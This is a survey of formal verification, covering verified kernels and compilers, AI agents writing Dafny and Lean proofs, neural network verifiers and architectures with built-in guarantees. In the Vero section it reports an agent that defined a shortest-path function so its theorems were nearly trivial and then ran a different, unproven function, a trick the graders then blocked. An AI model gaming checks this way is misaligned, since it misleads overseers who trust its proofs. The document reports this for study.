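CertiKOS is a framework for verifying kernels that run on several processors at once. Gu, Shao and colleagues used it to verify mC2, a kernel with 6,500 lines of C and assembly (*Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels*, 2019).

One of its components is a lock that works like the ticket system in a shop. A thread that wants the lock takes the next number and waits until the "now serving" counter reaches it. A thread that releases the lock adds 1 to that counter. Threads on different processors can interleave these steps in many ways. Gu and colleagues proved once that, whatever the order, the result is the same as if each thread acquired the lock in a single step. Proofs about code that uses the lock rely on this simpler description, so they don't have to deal with the ticket numbers.

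*CertiKOS* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2016) divided the kernel and its proof into more than 30 such layers, each adding one feature. Code in the upper layers cannot change the lock's counters directly, so adding a feature there does not require rechecking the lock's invariants. In seL4, by contrast, many operations can affect the same data.

| | seL4 | Hyperkernel | mC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of kernel code | 9,300 | 7,419 | 6,500 |
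| Lines of specification | 4,900 | 1,067 | 450 for system calls |
| Work | About 20 person-years for the proof | Several researchers for about a year, including design | Under 2 person-years for the proofs about concurrency |
| Processors | One | One | Several |

The effort figures for mC2 and seL4 are not directly comparable, because mC2's covers only the concurrency part of the proof and seL4's includes research and tools that later projects could learn from. Their specifications are also in different languages and describe different amounts of behaviour. Still, mC2 shows that a kernel can support several processors without a proof effort on seL4's scale. The mC2 kernel has no verified storage system, and its proof assumes a simpler memory model than x86 processors follow.

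Gu and colleagues compiled mC2 with a version of CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified one pass at a time. CompCert translates C into assembly through a series of intermediate languages. Each pass has a proof that the translated program behaves as the original did, and chaining these proofs gives a theorem about the whole compiler. The contracts between passes are demanding because each requires an exact definition of a whole language.

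For some of CompCert's passes, Leroy's group avoided verifying the most complicated algorithm. A processor has only a few registers, which are its fastest storage locations, so a compiler must decide which variables can share one. In CompCert, unverified code proposes an assignment of variables to registers, and a verified checker checks that it doesn't mix up values the compiled program still needs. If the check fails, compilation stops. Checking an assignment is much simpler than finding a good one, so the proof is simpler too.

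### When AI agents write the proofs

Language models can now write many proofs that used to require an expert. *DafnyBench*, by Loughridge and colleagues, tested whether models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 could add the invariants and other annotations that the verifier needed to more than 750 Dafny programs. The best model succeeded on 68% of the programs, and success fell as the amount of code and annotation grew. *AxDafny* (2026) later reached 92.7% on the same benchmark.

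*Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that programs made of several functions were much harder for the tested models to verify than single functions. Its benchmark, DafnyCOMP, has 400 programs of two to five functions. In 300 of them, the functions form a chain, each passing its result to the next. Models that verified over 58% of programs on earlier single-function benchmarks almost always failed on DafnyCOMP. On the chains, the best model verified 2% of programs with eight attempts at each, and most models stayed below 1%.

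A version of the paper by Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) names 13 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and three models each from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 7%. The paper gives an average of 3.69%, but its scores for individual models average only about 1.3%. In one typical failure, a model wrote a contract for a function that adds up a number's digits, but left out the guarantee that the result is never negative. The next function required a non-negative input, so the verifier rejected the whole program even though both functions were correct.

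However, the fall from 58% to 2% may partly reflect differences between the benchmarks, not just the difficulty of combining functions. Models fill in missing steps inside the code in DafnyBench, but they have to write the contracts in DafnyCOMP, where the programs also need more annotations. The 2025 paper attributes the fall to a basic limitation in the models' architecture, but newer models have since verified entire programs with many modules.

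Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vero* on 43 code repositories they had translated into Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Thirty were originally in Python, and the other 13 came from projects in languages designed for verification. Together they contain 743 functions for the agents to implement and 2,705 specifications. Each agent had 90 minutes per repository, and had to prove every specification for the repository to count as finished. Ye and colleagues ran each agent once with the code provided and once free to write its own.

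| Agent | Repositories finished with code provided | Repositories finished with its own code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 25 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The best agent proved 87.3% of the specifications when it wrote its own code, but no agent finished ten of the repositories in either mode. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are probably out of date and are less informative than which specifications were hard.

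Specifications that simply referred to another module or to several functions failed only slightly more often than others, so crossing module boundaries was not the main difficulty. The failure rate was 14.9 percentage points higher for specifications that used a definition supplied with the repository, and 11.7 points higher for those that called the same function repeatedly. In one repository, a "piggy bank" program for a blockchain, every agent proved the same 17 specifications and failed the same six. The 17 were about a single call, such as an attempt to insert a negative amount, while the six were about every state the system could reach, so proving them required an invariant.

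This fits the experience with seL4, where invariants took most of the work. It may also explain why DafnyCOMP was so hard. The models in DafnyCOMP had to write the contracts, whereas in *Vero* people had already written the specifications and fixed the interfaces. The models and tools also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the results are what we would expect if proving properties across module boundaries is easy once somebody has written the right contracts.

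Successful agents also gave their proofs a modular structure. In 80 of the 82 runs that finished a repository, the agent proved at least one helper theorem and used it to prove several specifications. GPT-5.5's longest proof, for a program that records deposits on a blockchain, has 6,052 lines and 99 helper theorems. The proof is organised by the program's four modules, and the theorems about each module rely only on those about the modules below it.

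### Choosing an algorithm that is easier to prove

When agents could write their own code, they sometimes made verification easier by choosing a simpler algorithm. Ye and colleagues found five such cases, in which the agents proved all 250 specifications. The same agents proved only 201 with the original code.

Three of the five cases involved the same program, which assigns workers to tasks at the lowest total cost. The original uses the Hungarian algorithm, a fast method that took 409 lines of Lean. Proving that its answer has the lowest cost requires an invariant that connects every intermediate step to the final cost. No agent managed this, and each proved only 12 of the 19 specifications. Given a free choice of algorithm, three agents wrote a 164-line program that tries every assignment and keeps the one with the lowest cost, and they proved all 19. But 20 workers and 20 tasks have about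 2.4 × 10^18 assignments, so the program would never finish in practice. It still met the specifications because they did not limit running time.

In the other two cases, agents replaced hand-written sorting code with a routine from Lean's library, which already comes with useful theorems. In one of these, the agent had also proved every specification for the original code, so the whole gain of 49 specifications came from the assignment program and a linked-list program.

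The assignment program could have been both fast and provable if it had used a checker, as CompCert does. Suppose worker 1 charges 1 for task 1 and 2 for task 2, while worker 2 charges 3 and 5. The Hungarian algorithm gives task 2 to worker 1 and task 1 to worker 2, for a total of 5. It can also produce a number for each worker, here 0 and 3, and for each task, here 0 and 2. A checker can confirm that, for every pair, the worker's number plus the task's number is no more than the price. Every assignment uses each worker and each task once, so none can cost less than 0 + 3 + 0 + 2 = 5, the total already found.

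A program could run the fast algorithm, make this check and try every assignment only if the check fails. Its answer would be correct even if the fast algorithm had a bug, so nobody would need to prove anything about that algorithm. The proof would not guarantee speed, because a bug could trigger the slow search.

Agents did not do better overall when they wrote the code themselves. Across 172 combinations of agent and repository, they finished 26 both ways, 13 only when they wrote the code and 17 only when they received it. The strongest agent did slightly better with its own code, finishing eight repositories only that way and six only with the code provided. Weaker agents often ran out of time or left code that did not compile. On a data-compression program, Claude Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications with the code provided and none with its own, because it had left three functions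 empty.

Agents also rarely changed their code when they got stuck on a proof. In one repository, Opus 4.8 worked on the same theorem in 16 separate files, trying to show that a function it had written was equivalent to one in the specification. It could have avoided the problem by using the specification's function.

### What the proof of a zlib program covered

A proof covers only the code and properties in its theorem, and it assumes that everything the code depends on works correctly. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. This theorem alone would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged. It also does not cover decompressing files that lean-zip did not compress, such as one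 made by an attacker.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation and had a Claude agent test the code with over 105 million runs, many on malformed files. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

The first bug was in the code that reads archive files, which had no proofs. This code didn't check the data size given in the file, so a 156-byte file could make the program request more memory than the computer had and crash. The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program can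 write far more data than fits.

The same blog post mentions a similar result from 2011, when researchers testing C compilers with randomly generated programs found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. In lean-zip, verifying the archive reader against a specification that limited memory use would have prevented the first bug. Preventing the second would have required verifying the runtime or using a simpler one.

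Even a theorem with the right name can be about the wrong code. While developing their benchmark, Ye and colleagues found that an agent had defined a shortest-path function as "the cost of the shortest path", which made its theorems almost trivial. The agent then told Lean to run a different function, which searched for a path. This second function gave correct answers on 20,440 test graphs, but the agent had proved nothing about it. They changed their grader to reject this trick.

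### Do cheap proofs remove the need for provable designs?

The results so far suggest that cheap proofs remove part of the need to design software around proof. The best agent in *Vero* finished 25 repositories without changing the code, and only two more when it could choose its own code. Most of the code it was given came from ordinary Python projects. Its runs cost about $106 per finished repository, although more than half of that spending is estimated. If agents can repair proofs as cheaply as they write them, changes like the one that took a person-year in seL4 could become much less of a problem.

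But translating the repositories into Lean had already removed some of the features that make ordinary software hardest to verify. Lean programs normally create new values instead of changing shared memory through pointers, and Ye and colleagues left out most concurrent programs. seL4's designers restricted these same features, and CertiKOS's layers help to control them. *Vero* therefore does not show that agents could verify an ordinary multi-processor kernel as its programmers wrote it.

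Making proofs easier to produce also does not make the specifications correct. Ye and colleagues found 38 errors in their own human-reviewed specifications, across nine repositories. Two specifications for the same function contradicted each other about how it should treat the character "=". Agents exposed such errors by proving that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code violated it. This method cannot find a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as a limit on running time.

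People still have to read the specification and decide which parts of the system to trust without proof, and the design affects how much work that takes. For mC2, they have to review 450 lines describing the system calls and 943 describing the hardware. They must also trust the proof checker and the tool that turns assembly into machine code.

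## Proving properties of a network after it has been trained

The programmers of seL4 and CompCert could change their code when a proof failed. Training produces a neural network's weights but no invariants or contracts, so a verifier given the finished network has to find every intermediate fact the proof needs.

### The verification question

Let f be the function the network computes, X the set of inputs the specification covers, and ψ a condition on the output. A verifier tries to determine whether ψ(f(x)) is true for every x in X. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. Hyperkernel's solver searched for counterexamples in much the same way.

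A well-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that give aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) used it in the latest round of an annual contest between verifiers, reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each network takes five numbers that describe where two aircraft are and how they are moving, and scores five possible pieces of advice. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Engineers can write this property down because the inputs are physical quantities.

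Nobody can write a formula that picks out every picture of a cat, so researchers who verify image classifiers usually check local robustness instead. They take one image that the network labels correctly and require the same label for every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most ε. If ε is 1/255, each value can change by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that properties of the entire input space are often intractable, while local ones can be analysed in practice.

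However, local robustness is a weak specification. A network that labels everything "cat" satisfies it for every photo of a cat. A proof for one photo also doesn't cover a photo of the same cat from another angle.

### Why the worst case is hard

Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its sum through unchanged, or off, returning 0. Once we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input with that pattern violates the property. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which allow 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, patterns.

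Guy Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017, proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also give fast solutions to a large class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The proof translates one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a unit that computes ReLU(B − A − C) returns 1 when this clause fails and 0 otherwise. With one such unit per clause, the output y₁ = 1 − (sum of these units) equals 1 only if every clause holds.

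The inputs could also be fractions, which have no meaning in 3-SAT. Two more units per variable can detect them, because ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) is 0 when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Let y₂ be the sum of these differences. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, so a fast verifier could be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Early verifiers took from seconds to days on the ACAS Xu questions and left some unfinished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 of these questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Ladner and colleagues also included 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools got every one right.

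### What intervals lose

Most current verifiers rely on bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, bounds on the network's internal values that hold for every input in X. The simplest version keeps an interval for each unit. If a lies between 0 and 1 and b lies between 1 and 2, then 2a − 3b lies between −6 (when a = 0 and b = 2) and −1 (when a = 1 and b = 1). A ReLU unit that receives this sum is always off, so the verifier can ignore its other state. If the interval for the final output satisfies ψ, the proof is finished.

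Intervals take little computation, but they discard the relations between units, which is why the range-tracking verifier failed on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The same happens if x lies between −1 and 1 and the output is the difference between two units that both compute ReLU(x + 1). Each unit lies in [0, 2], so the interval computed for the output is [−2, 2], although the output is always 0.

The missing relation can be more complicated than equality. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1], one unit computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and another computes y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The sum y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, so it lies in [−2, 2], but adding the separate intervals for y₁ and y₂, each [−2, 2], gives [−4, 4]. The intervals omit the constraint that |y₁| + |y₂| never exceeds 2.

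A network is a sequence of layers, so Hoare's rule for consecutive lines of code applies to it. Any true statement about the values between two layers can serve as a contract, but it is hard to find one that is strong enough to support the proof about the next layer and simple enough to compute with. A layer of 1,000 units has about 500,000 pairs that might be related, and the relation that matters may involve many units at once. Programmers usually know which facts the next line of code needs because they wrote that line to use them, whereas gradient descent leaves no record of which facts the next layer needs.

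The losses also add up with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this on networks with 256 units per layer by replacing tighter bounds with intervals at some intermediate layers. The final bounds moved by less than a millionth in a network with two layers, by up to 5.6 in one with four, and by up to 792 in one with six. All the bounds were still correct, but a classifier's scores rarely differ by hundreds, so the six-layer bounds would prove almost nothing.

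### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

A method called CROWN keeps more of the relations by writing each limit as a linear function of the network's input. In the example with two equal units, x + 1 is never negative, so both units compute exactly x + 1 and their difference cancels to 0, without anyone having to specify that the units are equal.

Units that can be either on or off are harder to handle. Let x now range from −3 to 1, so that z = x + 1 ranges from −2 to 2. CROWN encloses the graph of ReLU(z), which bends at 0, between two straight lines, z/2 + 1 above and λz below, where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The difference between the two units is therefore at most z/2 + 1 − λz. With λ = 0, this bound can reach 2, which is no better than intervals. With λ = 1/2, it is 1 for every z, so the output lies in [−1, 1]. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good values of λ, but even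 the best value doesn't give the exact answer here.

Branch-and-bound closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases. The verifier picks a unit that could be on or off, treats each possibility as a separate case and computes new bounds for each. Here, both units return x + 1 when x + 1 is at least 0, and both return 0 when it is negative, so the difference is 0 in both cases and the proof is complete. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting the cases it can't settle until it has settled them all, found a counterexample or run out of time.

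A verifier that uses only bounds is incomplete, meaning that it sometimes returns "unknown". Adding branch-and-bound makes it complete, so it always reaches an answer given enough time and memory, but the number of cases can double with each split. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques and computes bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

The number of units that need splitting depends on how a network computes its function. Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. For example, ReLU(z) equals ReLU(ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2), because the expression inside the outer brackets is just z. If z lies between 1 and 3, the original unit is always on, but both new inner units switch at z = 2. The 2026 competition had 120 questions about original and rewritten networks.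 The two best tools answered all of them, while another tool, Bright, answered 82.

CROWN expresses its bounds in terms of the network's input, so the verifier has to work through all the layers together, which takes a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin considered giving each GPU its own group of layers, but the GPUs would have had to exchange whole weight matrices on every pass. Instead, they split each layer's weights across two GPUs and reassembled the layer whenever the calculation reached it. This left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory use on wide networks by 34–39%.

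### CoVeNN: dividing the proof

CoVeNN, which Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) presented in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, saves memory by dividing the proof itself. It cuts a network into consecutive subnetworks and uses an existing verifier on each, with the guarantee of one subnetwork as the assumption of the next. The procedure has five steps:

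1. Choose the cuts. CoVeNN prefers boundaries between layers, places where few values cross, and subnetworks as large as the verifier can handle.
2. Compute a coarse range for every value at each cut, and try to prove the final property from the ranges at the last one.
3. If that fails, search for the smallest and largest values that actually occur, and guess ranges between these and the coarse ones.
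4. Ask the verifier to prove the guesses. Where it can't, loosen each guess by the amount that the verifier's own bounds show to be enough.
5. Try the final property again, and repeat from step 3 for up to four rounds.

The paper illustrates this with a small network with two inputs, x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 1], and the claim that output y₁ is always greater than output y₂. CoVeNN cuts the network in half, so that two values, n₁ and n₂, pass from the first half to the second. The coarse ranges, [−5, 5] for n₁ and [−10, 10] for n₂, are correct but too wide to prove the claim. The search finds values only in [−2, 2] and [−4, 4], but these ranges may be too narrow because a search can miss extreme cases. CoVeNN therefore uses [−3, 3] and [−5, 5] as a guess.

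The verifier can't prove the guessed ranges, but it proves that n₁ exceeds its range by at most 1 and n₂ by at most 2. CoVeNN therefore widens the ranges to [−4, 4] and [−7, 7], which the verifier has already proved for the first half. These ranges are narrow enough for the verifier to prove from the second half that y₁ is greater than y₂.

Duong and colleagues tested 20 properties on each of seven networks. The ResNets classify small photographs, and the VAEs compress an image and reconstruct it. The table shows how many properties the verifier NeuralSAT proved on the whole network, and how many CoVeNN proved by running NeuralSAT on the parts. The networks have more units than parameters (weights and constants) because they apply the same weights at many positions in the image.

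| Network | Layers | Units | Parameters | Proved whole | Proved with CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 20 | 43,000 | 10,000 | 3 | 20 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 39,000 | 0 | 19 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 283,000 | 113,000 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 627,000 | 230,000 | 0 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 700,000 | 348,000 | 0 | 18 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 706,000 | 0 | 13 |
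| Total | | | | 14 | 95 |

These figures come from the version submitted for review. The published abstract also reports nearly seven times as many proofs, and the conference slides give the same totals, 95 and 14. With α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier, the total rose from 11 to 59.

Much of the gain came from cutting the network into parts. Without the guessing and tightening, CoVeNN still proved 45 properties, including the same 13 for ResNet36, which it had cut into only three parts. Tightening helped more on other networks, raising the total from 9 to 18 for ResNet18 and from 3 to 20 for the base VAE.

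The whole-network runs failed because they exhausted the GPU's 24 gigabytes of memory or reached the one-hour time limit. With more GPU memory, the ordinary verifiers could probably prove some of the same properties. The results therefore resemble those for the Mars rover software, where checking the parts helped only once the whole system no longer fitted in memory. Neural networks are also easier to divide than the concurrent systems in that study, because each layer just passes its results to later ones.

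No verifier settled the other 42 properties. CoVeNN cannot produce counterexamples, so some of these properties may be false. All 140 properties are forms of local robustness. For a ResNet, the label must not change when the pixels change slightly, and for a VAE, the reconstruction must stay close to the original image.

CoVeNN's contracts are also less useful than the contract for binary search, which holds at every call. They are lists of ranges for internal values that a person cannot interpret, and they hold only for slightly altered versions of one image. For another image, CoVeNN has to find and prove new ranges for every part.

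### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which covered changes to anywhere from one pixel value to all 150,528. Three much smaller traffic-sign classifiers were harder. Each has fewer than 2 million parameters, and many of the weights are restricted to +1 or −1. No tool proved any of their 45 properties, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

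Size is therefore a poor guide to whether a network's properties can be proved, and the types of layer can matter more. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) tested three GPU verifiers on published networks that classify handwritten digits. Together, they settled 2,308 of 2,500 questions about ordinary ReLU networks, but only 128 of 400 about networks with max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several values.

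A verifier can also fail to prove a property because the property is false. On ReLU networks that classify small colour photographs, the same three tools settled 2,364 of 2,500 questions, 2,262 with counterexamples and only 102 with proofs. The 2,262 false properties could be proved only for a different network, however fast the verifier.

Dividing a system into several networks can also make it harder to verify. One competition benchmark covers networks that predict where a database stores a record. The original design is a tree in which the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers handled this selection step poorly or did not support it, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network for the competition.

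Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, add operations harder to bound than ReLU, such as multiplying two values that both depend on the input. The competition's main transformer benchmark has two image classifiers, each with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and only two or three layers. Their designers also replaced one standard layer type with another to make verification easier, and the networks label only about 60% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, each allowing every pixel value to change by 1/255.

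Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 properties held. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every case with a known counterexample, so a tool that always answered "holds" would have got the same score. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Mistakes like these are possible because most of the verifiers return an answer without a proof that a separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. Even so, they counted one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. They want to require checkable proofs eventually. For now, anyone who relies on a verified network has to trust thousands of lines of verifier code, rather than just a small checker as with a Lean proof.

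### Language models: missing compute and missing specifications

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the competition's two transformer classifiers. A language model runs its network again for every token (a word or part of a word) that it writes, so a property of a whole reply depends on hundreds or thousands of runs.

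Researchers can prove narrower properties of larger transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) propagates bounds through pretrained models on the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Its certificates concern attention heads, which set how strongly each position in a text draws on the others, and cover small sets of inputs, such as a region around five paraphrases of a sentence. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) extracts the part of a transformer that performs one task and uses a solver to check claims about that part on a finite list of inputs.

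*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a weaker guarantee about the whole model, namely a proven limit on how often it produces an unsafe output. The proof doesn't have to cover every possible input, but it still requires a definition of "unsafe".

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* lists the size of networks and their lack of formal specifications as separate obstacles. A computer with unlimited speed and memory would remove only the first. It could find out whether a language model that always picks the likeliest next token ever replies to a 1,000-token prompt with a particular person's phone number. That question is precise, but nobody can answer it today because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 such prompts. Even the unlimited computer could not find out whether the model ever gives harmful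 medical advice until somebody defined harmful advice in a form that a program can check.

Researchers built the competition's language benchmark without such a definition. It covers messages such as medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. The researchers generated rewordings of each message, partly with a language model, and used another network, Sentence-BERT, to turn each rewording into a list of numbers. They then took the smallest box containing those lists and required a classifier with about 4,000 parameters to give every point in the box the same label.

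α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples, so compute was not the obstacle. But a counterexample is only a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that Sentence-BERT would place there. A proof, in turn, does not cover a rewording that falls outside the box, and it assumes that Sentence-BERT, which is far larger than the classifier, has placed the sentences sensibly.

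## Networks designed so that guarantees carry through the layers

CoVeNN has to find new contracts for every image. A designer can avoid this by choosing a property that each layer preserves for every input. Checking each layer separately then proves the property for a whole network of any depth.

### Lipschitz constants

A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit change of its input. If two inputs to a layer with constant 2 are 0.1 apart, the outputs are at most 0.2 apart. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. For ten layers, this bound is 1,024 if each layer has constant 2 and 1 if each has constant 1.

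The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is always a correct upper bound on the network's constant, but it can be much too high. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the bound is 4, but together they return the original inputs, so the true constant is 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that this bound is typically very pessimistic for ordinary trained networks.

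Designers therefore fix the constants in advance. ReLU already has constant 1. A layer of weights has constant 1 if it only rotates or reflects its input, because that keeps every distance the same. In two dimensions, the layer could rotate its input by a single trainable angle, which gradient descent can set to any value without breaking the guarantee. For larger layers, formulas can turn any square matrix into a rotation or reflection.

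### The certified radius

Suppose an image classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and the vector of logits has Lipschitz constant 1 in Euclidean distance. Changing the image by a distance r then changes the logits by a vector Δ of length at most r. The winning class's lead over a rival shrinks by a − b, where a is the rival's entry in Δ and b is the winner's. Since (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2r², the lead shrinks by at most √2 · r. This worst case occurs when the winner's logit falls by r/√2 and the rival's rises by the same amount.

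The label therefore cannot change while √2 · r is smaller than the margin, the top logit's lead over its closest rival. The certified radius is margin/√2, or about 0.35 for a margin of 0.5. If the logits have Lipschitz constant L, the radius is margin/(L√2). With the bound of 1,024 on L, the certified radius for the same margin would be only about 0.00035.

Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. A radius of 0.35 allows a change of about 1.6/255 to every value, or about 90/255 to a single value.

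Computing the radius takes one run of the network and no verifier, but it requires a known Lipschitz constant. For one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network's margin falling from 10.2 to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

The program that computes the radius also has to be correct. A common method of estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a published certifier whose flaws let it report 98.42% of test digits as robust within a distance of 1.58, although attacks had found many failures within that distance.

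### What a constant of 1 rules out

A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not prevent a network from giving the right labels, because dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes which is highest. But reaching a good margin is difficult when each layer must have constant 1. For example, the absolute value of x has constant 1, and a network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Turning x into the pair (x, −x) has constant √2, and so does adding the two results, so multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound of 2. If the designer scales both layers down to constant 1, the network computes only half the absolute value.

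Units that sort pairs of values, or take absolute values directly, avoid this loss. Some networks of sorting units can approximate any single-output function with constant 1, and so can some ReLU networks in which each layer adds its result to its input. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has proved this for functions with several outputs.

Transformer attention layers have no finite constant, because they multiply values that both depend on the input. Squaring a number is a simple example, since going from 10 to 11 raises the square by 21, while going from 100 to 101 raises it by 201. Researchers have built modified attention layers with finite constants, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

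### Monotone networks

A network is monotone in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. For example, a lender might require a credit score to be monotone in income. This specification is easy to read and covers every applicant.

As *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) explains, the oldest designs use only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease. Each layer then preserves order, so the whole network does too. Interval bounds also become exact, because the lowest inputs give the lowest output and the highest inputs give the highest. These networks cannot contain the subtraction that made the interval verifier fail on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

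With ReLU, however, such a network can only compute convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between any two of their points. It cannot represent a score that is 0 at income 0 and 1 at incomes 1 and 2, because a convex function would be at most 0.5 at income 1. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes Runje and Shankaranarayana's remedy, which mixes ReLU with versions that bend the other way, such as −ReLU(−x). These networks can approximate any continuous monotone function. Designers can also require monotonicity in only some inputs by restricting the first-layer weights on those inputs and keeping all later weights non-negative.

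### Output layers that enforce constraints

Other specifications concern how the outputs relate to each other. Suppose a network sets how much power two stations generate, and the total must be exactly 100 megawatts. A projection layer at the end of the network can guarantee this by moving the two values to the nearest pair that adds up to 100. If the earlier layers produce 70 and 40, the projection layer returns 65 and 35. Penalising violations during training makes them rarer but does not rule them out.

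*Pinet* (2025) uses such a layer for convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. The set can depend on the input, so the required total could change every hour. *CAffNet* (2026) proves that its network's output satisfies any number of linear constraints, as long as they can all be satisfied at once.

A network with these layers can still approximate a function that obeys the constraints. Projecting the output onto a convex set never moves it further from any point in the set, so the projection cannot make the approximation worse. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for a different kind of layer.

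Requiring convexity rules out some problems, though. A car may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the path halfway between those two hits the obstacle. *ENFORCE* (2025) lists only two earlier methods for nonlinear equality and inequality constraints that involve both the input and the output. In the power station example, the guarantee also doesn't cover cost, so another split might be much cheaper than 65 and 35.

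### Certified training

Certified training keeps the architecture fixed and trains the weights so that the network is easier to verify. For each training image, it usually computes interval bounds on each class's score (its logit) over all allowed changes to the image. It then calculates the error as if the correct class had its lowest possible score and every other class had its highest. If the correct class scores between 2 and 5 and another class scores between 1 and 3, the worst-case margin is 2 − 3 = −1. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise this margin above 0.

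Interval bounds ignore cancellation between units, so this training favours networks that rely less on it. A related method rewards networks whose units stay either on or off across all the allowed changes, which leaves branch-and-bound fewer cases to split. If every unit were stable, the network would be easy to verify but could compute only a linear function near each image.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trained the same seven-layer architecture in two ways, allowing each value of a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 2/255. The first network learned only from adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool it. The second also trained on interval bounds and learned to imitate the first network's internal values.

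| | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| Correct under a strong set of attacks | 73.3% | 70.7% |
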